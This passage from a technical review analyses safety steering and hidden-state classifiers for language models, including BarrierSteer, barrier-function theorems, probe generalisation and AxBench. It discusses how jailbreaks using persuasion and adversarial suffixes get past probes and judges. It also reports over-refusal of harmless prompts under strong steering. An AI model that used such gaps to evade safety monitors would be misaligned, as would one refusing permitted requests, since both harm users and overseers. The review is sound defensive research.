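Tran and colleagues use α = 0.01 in their main experiments. Since e^(−0.01) is 0.990, this bound shrinks by about 1% per step and takes log(2)/0.01, or about 69 steps, to halve. After 500 steps, up to 0.7% of the original violation could remain. Exponential decay never reaches zero, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the state ever enters the safe set.

A single update may not reach the safe set. A larger α doesn't fully solve the problem, because the condition uses a straight-line approximation to a curved boundary. Suppose h is a single number and B(h) = 1 − h², so that the safe set runs from −1 to 1. At h = 3, B is −8 and its slope is −6. With α = 1, the condition is −6u − 8 ≥ 0, and the smallest move that satisfies it is u = −1.33. This move would reach the boundary exactly if B were a straight line, but it leads to h = 1.67, where B is still −1.78.

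#### How well the idealised dynamics fit real decoding

A car drifting off the road will be in nearly the same place a moment later, but a language model's hidden states at successive tokens need not be close to each other. The model computes each one afresh from a new token, and replacing "now" with "not" can produce a very different state.

The architecture makes the mismatch worse. BarrierSteer edits the state at layer 20, but the next token's state at that layer depends on earlier positions only through the keys and values at layers 1 to 20, which the edit comes too late to change. A correction can therefore affect the next state at layer 20 only by changing which token the model picks, or through the controller's own record of the previous state. Otherwise, the next state is the same as it would have been without the edit. So unlike in the 69-step calculation, a violation doesn't shrink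 by 1% at each step.

That record turns out to be important. In the proof, the state moves from h_t with velocity u, but the algorithm adds u to h_(t−1). If the gradient of B is the same everywhere, a correction then gives

B(h'_t) = B(h_(t−1)) − αB(h_t)

If the previous state scored 2 and the current one scores −1, then with α = 0.01 the steered state scores 2.01, so a single update takes it well inside the safe set. If both states score −1, the steered one scores −0.99, which is the 1% improvement from the theorem. The correction mainly cancels the latest drop in the score, and α adds a small increase.

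This may be why BarrierSteer works with small values of α. Even at α = 0.001, static attacks on Qwen2 1.5B succeeded only 0.2% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the unprotected model. The theorem's rate is far too slow to explain that result, since a violation would take about 690 steps to halve.

Tran and colleagues claim only that the approximation is useful for choosing a direction near the current state. They recompute the scores at every token and don't use the approximation to predict a whole answer.

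A more basic limit is that the theorem holds regardless of what the classifier detects. Because the controller can move the state in any direction, it can meet the barrier condition for any smooth score wherever the gradient isn't zero. If the training labels had marked French text instead of harmful text, Theorem 1 would hold unchanged. It therefore does not support the premises that the labels match human judgement and that the classifier is right on new states. The control theory does provide an efficient way to compute a correction that depends on the current state, and a way to add new constraints without retraining the old ones.

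### A strict margin in continuous time

A barrier function stops a state from crossing the boundary but allows it to come arbitrarily close. Since no classifier is exact, it would be better to keep the state some distance away. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller can maintain such a margin in a mathematical model of a transformer.

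They build on *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025), which treats the network's depth as time, so that the token vectors move continuously rather than jumping from one layer to the next. A toxicity score q, computed from the last token's vector, must stay below a threshold γ, so the safety score is b = γ − q.

The controller may move only the first token, which acts like an adjustable prefix to the prompt. The control sets this token's velocity, and the token's position influences the last token's velocity through attention. Changing the control therefore doesn't immediately change b or its rate of change, only how fast that rate is changing, much as pressing a car's accelerator immediately changes its acceleration but not its position or speed.

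Silvestre and colleagues therefore apply the barrier condition twice. They define b_1 = db/dt + αb and control its rate of change so that b_1 stays nonnegative, which ensures db/dt ≥ −αb. They prove that for almost every choice of attention weights, the first token has enough influence to do this. The score must be twice differentiable and have a nonzero gradient on and beyond the boundary. As with BarrierSteer, nearly any smooth score qualifies, whatever it measures.

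#### How the filter keeps its distance

Singh and colleagues add a margin ε with a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the state approaches the margin. One of their choices is

V(b) = log(b/(b − ε))

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.69 at b = 0.2, 2.40 at b = 0.11 and 4.62 at b = 0.101. If the controller keeps V below some finite value, b can never get down to 0.1. The control law does this by making V decay towards its value at a chosen clearance b_c, which is larger than ε. The theorem then gives

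b(t) ≥ min(b(0), b_c) > ε

In the simulation, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and b_c = 0.3. If a state starts with b = 0.45, b may fall to 0.3 but no further, so the toxicity score never exceeds 0.2. If a state starts with b = 0.2, b can't fall any lower, and the controller raises it towards 0.3.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- A state that starts below the clearance b_c must already be moving away from the boundary fast enough.
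- The state must stay in a region where the first token has enough influence and the score's gradient isn't zero. "Almost every choice of weights" refers to one state at a time, so somebody has to check this condition for the particular model. The theorem doesn't ensure that the state stays in the region.
- The control must act continuously and can be as strong as necessary. The required strength grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero.

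Treating depth as time also limits what the theorem covers. One run of the continuous system corresponds to one pass through the network, which produces one token. The model then adds that token to the prompt and starts again from a new initial state, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this state meets the starting conditions. BarrierSteer's theorem approximates the steps from token to token, while this one covers the pass through the layers for a single token, and neither covers a complete answer.

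Singh and colleagues write that their guarantees concern the mathematical model and its score, and they claim nothing about deployed language models. Their simulated transformer has one attention head and two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 trials without disturbances, no state crossed the safety boundary. The median closest approach was 0.34 with their filter and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier function.

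Even in this tiny system, 1.3% of trials crossed the margin, although the theorem rules that out. The simulation updates the control at intervals instead of continuously, and the equations become very sensitive close to the margin. Singh and colleagues suggest this as a plausible cause but haven't confirmed it by shortening the intervals. Keeping the extra distance also took much more control effort, an average of 24.2 compared with 0.43.

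When an adversary disturbed the control signal by up to 0.1, states crossed the safety boundary in 18% of trials with the margin, compared with 55% with the ordinary barrier. For disturbances of up to 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%, so the margin helped much less against larger disturbances.

#### From a smooth score to the real one

The proof needs a smooth score, which many real classifiers don't provide. Singh and colleagues propose running the filter on a smooth imitation, or surrogate, and give a simple bound on the error this introduces. Let q be the real classifier's score and q̃ the surrogate's. Suppose that the two never differ by more than η, for any possible state. If the filter keeps the surrogate at least ε below the threshold, then

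q ≤ q̃ + η ≤ γ − ε + η

The real score stays below γ as long as ε is larger than η. For instance, if γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the surrogate never exceeds 0.4, so the real score never exceeds 0.44.

Nobody knows a margin η large enough to extend this argument to the latent–semantic safety gap. With human judgement in place of the real classifier, η would make up for the classifier's mistakes only if it covered the worst error on any state the filter might reach.

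With yes-or-no judgements, the bound fails if the classifier makes a single mistake. Text that people would call unsafe gets a 1, text they would call safe gets a 0, and the threshold is 0.5. If the classifier scores one unsafe state below 0.5, its error there is more than 0.5, so η is also more than 0.5. The margin would have to be larger than η, but no state can be more than 0.5 below the threshold because toxicity scores can't go below zero.

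## What a hidden-state classifier learns from its labels

Every constraint method starts from examples that people or software have labelled safe or unsafe. The first two premises, that the labels match human judgement and that the classifier is right on new states, depend on these examples. The theorems don't cover either premise.

### What the label describes

A label can apply to the user's request, the answer so far or the finished answer, and these labels can differ. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses, the request is harmful but the answer is safe. If the model instead begins "Certainly. You will need the following", those words are harmless by themselves, but they begin a dangerous answer.

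The labels used to train LiSeCo's probes describe comments written by people, not requests to the model or its answers. SaP learns from the hidden state at the last token of a sequence, which can draw on all the earlier tokens through attention. But during generation it applies its constraints at every token, so most of the states it tests come from unfinished text.

BarrierSteer labels each finished answer as safe or unsafe and copies that label to the hidden state of every token. If an unsafe answer has 300 tokens, Tran and colleagues train on 300 unsafe states, including the state for a word like "Certainly". They justify this by noting that a hidden state carries information about the prompt and all the text so far, not just the current word.

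A better defence of copying the label is that the copied labels estimate R(s), the probability that the finished text will be unsafe given state s. A safe set should depend on this probability. Suppose the model reaches much the same state in 100 conversations, and 30 of them end in a harmful answer. Then 30% of the copied labels for that state are unsafe, so the estimate of R(s) is 0.3. Labels based only on the text so far would mark the opening words as harmless, even when a harmful answer follows.

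BarrierSteer's training loss makes little use of this information, though. Take a state from which a fraction p of answers turn out unsafe. Let m be the margin in the loss and λ the weight on unsafe examples. With one barrier function, a score of 0 has an average penalty of λpm, and a score of −m has an average penalty of (1 − p)m. No other score does better than the cheaper of these two, so the best classifier passes the state when

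p < 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, even a perfectly trained classifier would pass states with a risk of up to 50%. Rejecting every state with a risk above one in ten thousand would require λ = 9,999. The learned safe set may therefore include states much riskier than the word "safe" suggests, even if every label is correct.

In BarrierSteer's main experiments, all the training answers respond to requests for harmful behaviour, so the safe answers are probably mostly refusals, and the unsafe ones comply. A classifier could fit these labels well by distinguishing compliance from refusal, without learning much about harm. It would then flag helpful answers to harmless requests, which might partly explain why over-refusal rose so much at the strongest steering setting. Tran and colleagues did not test this explanation.

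Copying labels also makes the dataset look larger than it is. The 320 training behaviours from HarmBench gave about 2.75 million labelled states per model, about 8,600 per behaviour. States from the same answer share a label and most of their context, so they are far from independent. The share of unsafe states in the training set also varied widely between models. It was 54% for Ministral 8B but only 4% for Llama 2 7B, which refused most of the requests.

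### One judge for training and testing

Tran and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, both to label the training answers and to measure how many harmful answers remained after steering. Any mistake the classifier makes consistently will affect both steps and won't show up in the results.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to attack prompts, and people would call 200 of them harmful. The judge labels 180 of them harmful but misses 20 that are written as fiction. Those 20 are labelled safe in the training data, so the barrier function learns to treat similar answers as safe. If steering then eliminates the other 180, the reported rate of harmful answers is 0%, although the true rate is 2%.

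Steering could also increase the harm that the judge misses. It pushes states towards regions with safe labels, and some of those regions lead to harmful fiction. If 30 of the 180 recognised answers turn into harmful fiction instead of refusals, the true rate is 5%, but the rate measured by the judge is still zero.

Tran and colleagues tested on 80 behaviours that were not in the training set. This is a good check against memorising particular requests, but it doesn't reveal the judge's errors, because the judge makes the same kinds of errors on new behaviours.

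The judge may also wrongly label some harmless answers as harmful. The barrier function then learns to flag them, and the evaluation counts their absence as an improvement, which can make a method look better than it is. The over-refusal test partly guards against this because it uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts and a separate judge.

How much this matters depends on how well the judge agrees with people, which Tran and colleagues don't report. A single agreement rate wouldn't be enough, because a judge's errors can be concentrated in one kind of text. For example, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts that had jailbroken three chat models. It detected at least 97.8% of the prompts with adversarial suffixes, but only 0%, 6.8% and 17.8% of those that used persuasion. Llama Guard classified requests in this test,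 so the figures don't apply to the HarmBench classifier, which judges answers, but that classifier's accuracy might also vary with the kind of text.

The effect on a reported rate is easy to calculate. If a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then a true rate r appears as

sr + f(1 − r)

If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (f = 0.01), a true harmful rate of 20% appears as 18.8%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But steering changes the mix of answers. If s drops to 0.3 on the new mix, a true rate of 2% appears as about 1.6%, while a true rate of zero appears as 1%. A large fall in harmful answers can therefore be real even if the judge is mediocre, but differences between methods that both score near zero are very weak evidence of a real difference.

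A second judge trained on different data would expose some of these errors. Human readers would be better, and they would only need to read a sample. If they read 300 randomly chosen answers and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 1%.

### Probes that learned the wording

Even perfect labels don't determine what the classifier uses to predict them. Wang, Wei and colleagues studied this in *False Sense of Security* (2025) for probes that classify requests. They used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their standard probe was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the surface that separates two groups with the widest gap. Its input was the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the last layer.

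Wang and colleagues drew harmful prompts from seven public datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions, and from two sets of factual questions. They trained a probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, then tested it on held-out prompts from the same two. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets not used in training. They summarise the result as a fall in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the harmful datasets and by only 4 to 21 on Dolly, which is harmless. The probes labelled most prompts from the new datasets harmless, whether or not they were.

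The table shows the share of prompts that each probe flagged as harmful. A good probe would flag almost nothing in Dolly and almost everything in HarmBench.

| Model | Trained with BeaverTailsEval: Dolly | Trained with BeaverTailsEval: HarmBench | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions: HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.4% | 29.5% | 9.4% | 7.5% |
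| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8% | 16.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.0% | 30.5% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.4% | 21.0% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

In 9 of the 14 cases in the table, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless dataset than of the harmful one, so something other than harm was driving its score. This is evidence against the idea that the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones and only had the threshold in the wrong place.

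The phrasing of the training data probably explains part of this. The harmful prompts in ForbiddenQuestions are questions, while most of the harmless prompts in Alpaca are instructions. A probe could separate them by learning to label questions harmful and instructions harmless. HarmBench consists largely of instructions, so such a probe would label most of its prompts harmless.

Wang and colleagues ran several further tests to find out what the probes had learned:

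- They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which simply count words and short phrases, on the same datasets. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. This shows that the datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary, though not that the probes did it that way.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in four datasets while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites.
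- They had GPT-4o paraphrase these rewrites to remove the typical phrasing. The probes then correctly passed 83% to 100% of them.
- They tested harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80%.

The rewriting test is the most direct, but GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and some results are odd enough ("lauder clothes" for "launder money") that a model could reasonably treat them as misspelt harmful requests. The paraphrasing result is also weaker than it looks, because the same kind of probe passes most unfamiliar text anyway. Together, though, the tests and the failures on new datasets are good evidence that these probes relied mainly on wording.

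Changing the probe's design did not help much. Logistic regression and a small neural network also had 99% accuracy on the original data for Gemma 3 4B, but only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. When the probe used the first or middle layer instead of the last, accuracy on an unseen harmful dataset stayed below 50% in every case. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave similar results to chat models.

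When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested, far better than the probes. The models could evidently distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, so the probes failed because of how they had learned to use the hidden states.

#### Why a probe prefers the wrong feature

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first represents meaning and is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The second represents wording and is 3 for phrasing typical of the harmful dataset and −3 for phrasing typical of the harmless one. The training data contain only the states (1, 3) and (−1, −3).

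Either number would separate the two groups perfectly. The SVM looks for the widest gap, so it gives more weight to the larger difference and uses the score

meaning + 3 × wording

where a positive score counts as harmful. A harmful request in innocent wording, (1, −3), scores 1 − 9 = −8 and passes. A harmless request in suspicious wording, (−1, 3), scores −1 + 9 = 8, and the probe flags it. These are the two kinds of error that Wang and colleagues found.

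Once the training data also includes harmless requests in suspicious wording, (−1, 3), wording alone no longer predicts the label, and the surface with the widest gap depends only on the first number. The new probe classifies all four combinations correctly, including harmful requests in innocent wording, which were not in its training data. The difference comes from the added examples alone, because the hidden states and the type of classifier are unchanged.

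### Evidence that the models represent meaning

Linear separability is weaker evidence for a good probe than it first appears, because a clean split between two datasets doesn't show which difference the probe found. Saglam and colleagues gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence of about 15 tokens asking them to think step by step. A flat surface separated the hidden states for the two versions even more consistently than it separated those for different scientific fields. Many kinds of differences are evidently separable in hidden states.

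Saglam and colleagues trained their guardrail on WildJailbreak, a dataset with the kind of contrast missing from the data for Wang's probes. It contains harmful and harmless requests, and both kinds come in direct and adversarial wording. The harmless adversarial prompts use the role-play and invented scenarios typical of jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous, so a probe can't predict harm just by detecting a suspicious scenario.

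For Llama 3.1 8B, the guardrail separated harmful from harmless prompts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time. Although trained only on WildJailbreak, it also blocked nearly all direct harmful requests in an evaluation that included HarmBench. Its main drawback was that it blocked more of the harmless prompts with adversarial wording. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that other datasets and models still need testing.

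#### The same request in another language

Translation offers a stricter test, because it changes every word and keeps the meaning. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, gave models the same requests in several languages and measured how the hidden states grouped together at each layer. They used the silhouette score. If a state's average distance to its own group is d, and its average distance to the nearest other group is D, the score is

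(D − d)/max(d, D)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart. Yang and colleagues calculated it once with states grouped by language and once by request. In the early and late layers, the states clustered mainly by language. In the middle layers, "How can I build a bomb?" in English was closer to its Swahili translation than to other English requests. They use the term "semantic bottleneck" for the layer where grouping by meaning scores highest relative to grouping by language.

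A small neural network classifier trained at this layer to recognise harmful requests in English, Chinese and Korean also worked on Swahili. It was more accurate in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili. For the Qwen2.5 family, the gains tapered off as the models improved, and a saturating curve fitted the results closely (R² = 0.988). A curve with three free parameters can easily fit a few models from one family, but the direction of the effect makes sense, because the classifier can't detect the meaning of a Swahili request unless the model's hidden states represent it.

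Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole model to use the small network's output when writing its answers. The safety training was in only the same three languages. Attacks in Swahili on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 56% for the original model and 44% to 57% for six other training methods. The 13% rate reflects fine-tuning as well as the network, so it doesn't measure what a probe could achieve by itself.

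The layer also mattered. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate was 2.8% with the network at the bottleneck and 8.0% at the final layer. A better layer can make meaning easier to find, but a probe there can still learn the wording if wording and harm always occur together in the training data. This result therefore need not conflict with Wang's finding that the layer made little difference.

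#### Harm or refusal

Token position also affects what a probe learns. The harmfulness signal is strongest at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal appears afterward, at the formatting tokens. Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two signals using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the average for refused harmful requests at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the average for accepted harmless requests at the last formatting token. A probe at the last formatting token could therefore do very well on ordinary prompts by detecting whether the model is about to refuse. It would then fail on successful jailbreaks, since these are harmful requests that the model accepts.

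Such a probe would also learn the model's mistaken refusals. Saglam and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 48 of 1,000 direct harmless requests, including one for SpongeBob SquarePants's Facebook password.

Zhao and colleagues built a classifier called Latent Guard from the states at the end of the instruction. At each layer, they averaged the states of 100 harmful prompts and, separately, those of 100 harmless prompts. To classify a new prompt, they measured how much closer its state was to the harmful average than to the harmless one, and averaged this difference over all layers.

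This simple classifier generalised fairly well. It correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had refused, whereas Wang's probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and selected the prompts differently. Latent Guard also recognised at least 91% of jailbreaks with adversarial suffixes, and fine-tuning the models on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance hardly changed the harmfulness signal it uses.

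The probe was much less reliable elsewhere. It detected all the template-based jailbreaks on the two Llama models but only 54% on Qwen2, and its detection rates for persuasion were between 42% and 75%. Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive prompts moved the hidden state to the harmless side, so the model seems to have represented the request itself as harmless. Adjusting the threshold can't make a probe reliable when the representation it reads is wrong.

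Refusal does not explain all the probe failures Wang reports, because probes on base models, which never learned to refuse, did just as badly. Wording and refusal are separate shortcuts, and a probe can learn either.

### One barrier and 14 kinds of harm

Tran and colleagues tested how well a classifier trained on one kind of harm works on others. They took 14 risk categories from the WildGuardMix dataset, such as cyberattacks, copyright violations and mental health crises, with 400 prompts in each. For every category, they trained a separate barrier function for Qwen2 1.5B on 320 prompts and kept the other 80 for a combined test set of 1,120.

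| Steering on Qwen2 1.5B | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 22.77% |
| One category's barrier, average of 14 | 4.74% |
| All 14 barriers combined | 0.86% |
| All 14 combined, linear probes instead of neural networks | 2.89% |

A single barrier clearly reduced harm beyond the category it was trained on. If harm were spread evenly over the categories and each barrier worked only on its own category, one barrier would lower the overall rate of harm to about 21%. Even the least effective barrier, trained on toxic language, lowered it to 6.61%.

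A barrier trained on one risk category may work on others without having learned a general idea of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are much more alike. If a barrier for copyright violations had learned to separate compliance from refusal, it would probably also work on cyberattacks. Testing it on other categories can't show whether it learned this or a broad representation of harm, because both would reduce harmful answers in every category.

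Some of the reduction in harm here may come from answers that are unhelpful or incoherent. A test on harmless prompts would help check this, but Tran and colleagues don't report one for this experiment. They used a steering strength of α = 1. At that strength in the HarmBench experiments, which used different barrier functions, the same model refused 77% of harmless XSTest prompts, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

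The combined score is even harder to interpret. With the log-sum-exp formula at κ = 0.01, it is negative unless the 14 scores average at least 264, and training does nothing to push them that high. With α = 1, the barrier condition requires each correction to make up the whole shortfall at once, as judged by a linear estimate. Such a correction could be very large, and large corrections tend to damage the text.

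The results for other values of κ fit this explanation. At κ = 1, the minimum average is only about 2.6, and the rate of harmful answers was 4.3%. Between κ = 2 and κ = 50, where the merged score comes close to the lowest of the 14, the rate was 7.6% to 9.0%, which is worse than with a single barrier. Tran and colleagues suggest that a small κ works better because the correction then takes more categories into account. They may be right, but a small κ also makes the correction much stronger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

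The comparison with linear probes is slightly better controlled, since both versions used the same data and formula. The difference between 2.89% and 0.86% is about 23 answers out of 1,120. Neural networks probably fit these labels better than linear probes do, but the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the HarmBench classifier again provided both the labels and the scores. Wang's experiments suggest that making a classifier more flexible doesn't stop it from learning the wrong feature.

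### Why some probes generalise

For the probes that transferred best, the training data or the token position they read made shortcuts less useful. Saglam's data included harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Yang's covered three unrelated languages, so no single vocabulary could predict the label. Zhao's classifier read the hidden state at a position where it depends more on the request than on whether the model will refuse it. The probes that failed were trained on data with one source for each label, so they could separate the labels by style.

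It is hard to say how much each of these choices contributed, because the studies used different models, datasets and measures of success, and none of them varied all the choices separately. The case for better training data seems strongest, because Wang and colleagues changed the layer, the type of classifier and the type of model without fixing the problem. It should also be fairly easy to act on, since anyone training a probe can add harmless examples written in the style of the harmful ones and test the probe on datasets not used in its training.

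A classifier that monitors answers needs two important kinds of examples that are missing from its training data. The first is helpful answers to harmless requests, so that compliance alone doesn't predict the unsafe label. The second is answers written while steering is on, with new labels from the judge. BarrierSteer's labels come from the original model's answers, so they don't show whether the model will answer safely after its hidden state is edited.

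Most of the evidence on generalisation concerns requests, and judging an unfinished answer is probably harder. BarrierSteer worked on new harmful behaviours, but in the main test these came from the same benchmark as its training data, and the same nine attack methods produced the prompts. This test is much closer to the one on which all of Wang's probes scored above 98% than to the one on which they failed. Tran and colleagues also tried a tenth, adaptive attack that they had kept out of the training data. BarrierSteer reduced its success rate, but on most of the models many of these attacks still worked.

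## Why changing the classifier's score may not change the text

A classifier can correctly label every hidden state that ordinary prompts produce and still be a poor guide to editing those states. It can detect harm using a part of the state that merely correlates with harm, but steering can prevent harm only if it changes a part that the later layers use to produce the text. Premise 3, that steering changes the text as well as the score, holds only if these two parts overlap enough.

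### An example with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. It is near (2, 2) before unsafe text and near (−2, −2) before safe text. The model's next words depend only on the second number, y, and the probability that they are unsafe is σ(y). That probability is 0.88 at (2, 2) and 0.12 at (−2, −2).

A probe that uses only the first number, with its boundary at zero, classifies all these states correctly. The smallest edit that moves (2, 2) to the boundary gives (0, 2). The constraint now holds, but the second number hasn't changed, so the probability of unsafe text is still 0.88.

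A probe that adds the two numbers is just as accurate, and its smallest edit ends at (0, 0), where the probability is 0.50. The table includes two more probes.

| What the probe reads | State after the edit | Length of the edit | Probability of unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 × first + second | (−0.4, 1.2) | 2.53 | 0.77 |
| First + second | (0, 0) | 2.83 | 0.50 |
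| Second number | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.50 |

All four probes have perfect accuracy on the original states, so no test on such states could tell you which one to steer with.

A probability of 0.50 is still far too high. Pushing the state further past the boundary lowers it only if the edit also lowers y, which has to fall to about −2.2 for a probability of 0.10. With the probe that adds the two numbers, we can require the sum to be at most −4.4, and the edit then ends at (−2.2, −2.2). If we set the same limit for the probe that reads the first number, the edit ends at (−4.4, 2), and the probability stays at 0.88 however strongly we steer.

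### Why the smallest edit finds the classifier's mistakes

The probe on the first number works because the two numbers rise and fall together in the original states. The edit breaks this pattern by changing one number without the other, and the result, (0, 2), is unlike anything in the training data.

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, which leaves much more room for this kind of error. For a linear probe, the smallest edit runs along the probe's weight vector w. Suppose that the text depends only on the state's component along some direction u, and let c be the cosine similarity between w and u. An edit of length L then moves the state a distance cL along u, which accounts for a share c² of the change in the probe's score. If c = 0.3, that share is 9%, and the other 91% of the improvement in the score comes from changes that have no effect on the text.

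In GPT-OSS, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was 0.16, so an edit of length 10 along the harm direction would move the state only 1.6 along the refusal direction. The later layers aren't linear, so this is at best a rough guide to how the edit affects the text.

Requiring the smallest edit makes the problem worse. If a classifier is very sensitive to something irrelevant, the smallest edit will mostly change that. Neural networks are known to have this weakness. People can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. They find these changes by following the classifier's gradient, which is also how some steering methods find their edits. In the worst case, such a method is running an adversarial attack on its own classifier, making the score safe while the text stays harmful.

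Large edits tend to damage the text, so there is good reason to keep edits small, but a small edit can still resemble a natural change. In the example, the difference between the average safe state and the average unsafe one is (−4, −4). An edit in that direction may change more than necessary, but it changes both numbers, including the one that affects the text.

### Information that a model doesn't use

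Researchers who used probes to study language encountered this problem well before anyone used probes to steer chatbots. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of this work, that researchers train the probe after the model and for a different task. If the probe does well, the hidden states contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information to produce its output. Early studies largely assumed that it did.

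Some studies in the review trained probes on networks with random weights. These probes still recovered a significant amount of information, although a random network has never learned to use any of it. Some of the information a probe can read is present simply because the input passes through the network.

In a more direct test, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. If every sentence is in the past tense, for instance, tracking tense can't help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states. As Belinkov writes, this casts doubt on causal claims about properties that a probe finds.

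The evidence is mixed. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that when a property was easier to extract from the hidden states, the model's predictions were more likely to be consistent with it. But Tamkin and colleagues (2020) found that the features with the best probing results were not always the ones that mattered when they fine-tuned the model. High probe accuracy is probably some evidence that a model uses a property, but it is far from proof.

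A nonlinear probe's accuracy may also come from its own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this by giving words random labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Selectivity tended to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones.

BarrierSteer's classifiers have plenty of that capacity. The four networks that Tran and colleagues trained for Qwen2 1.5B have 23.6 million parameters in total, compared with about 2.75 million labelled states. The random-label control has no obvious equivalent for these classifiers. Belinkov notes that the control suits properties of single words and that how to apply it to whole sentences is less clear, let alone to the harmfulness of an answer.

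To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Changing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found does change the output. Researchers need to test a safety classifier in the same way before relying on it for steering, however accurate it is.

### Later layers can undo an edit

Even an edit to the right part of the state can lose its effect in later layers. SaP and BarrierSteer both edit the state at layer 20, but all the later layers still use the prompt's unedited keys and values.

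In the two-number example, suppose an edit lowers y from 2 to 0. A later attention layer averages y over the prompt, where it is still 2 everywhere, and adds the result to the current state. That brings y back to 2 and the probability of unsafe text back to 0.88. Without the edit, y would have reached 4 and the probability would have been 0.98. So the edit has some effect, but much less than one would expect from layer 20 alone.

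A later layer could also cancel the edit completely. If it adds 2 to y whenever y is below 1 and nothing otherwise, y ends up at 2 with or without the edit.

Editing more layers makes it harder for later layers to undo a correction. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and position, so no later layer could restore it. LiSeCo also applies its constraint at every layer. Tran and colleagues don't measure how often later layers turn a corrected state into unsafe text. A check that needs fairly little compute would be to compare the next-token probabilities with and without each edit. If the classifier's score at layer 20 improves a lot but the probabilities barely change, the correction has little effect on the text.

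### Detection and steering on the same benchmark

The toy examples show that a good detector can be bad at steering. To see how often this happens in real models, we need to test the same methods on both detection and steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) does this for concepts in general, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than for safety. The comparison used 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 144 training examples per concept.

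For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that expressed the concept from texts that didn't, and was scored by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method tried to bring the concept into the answer. Another LLM rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into incoherent text.

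| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods were statistically indistinguishable at detection, but ReFT-r1's steering score was more than five times the linear probe's. Too little steering strength is unlikely to explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept, used half of the instructions to pick the best one, and scored it on the other half.

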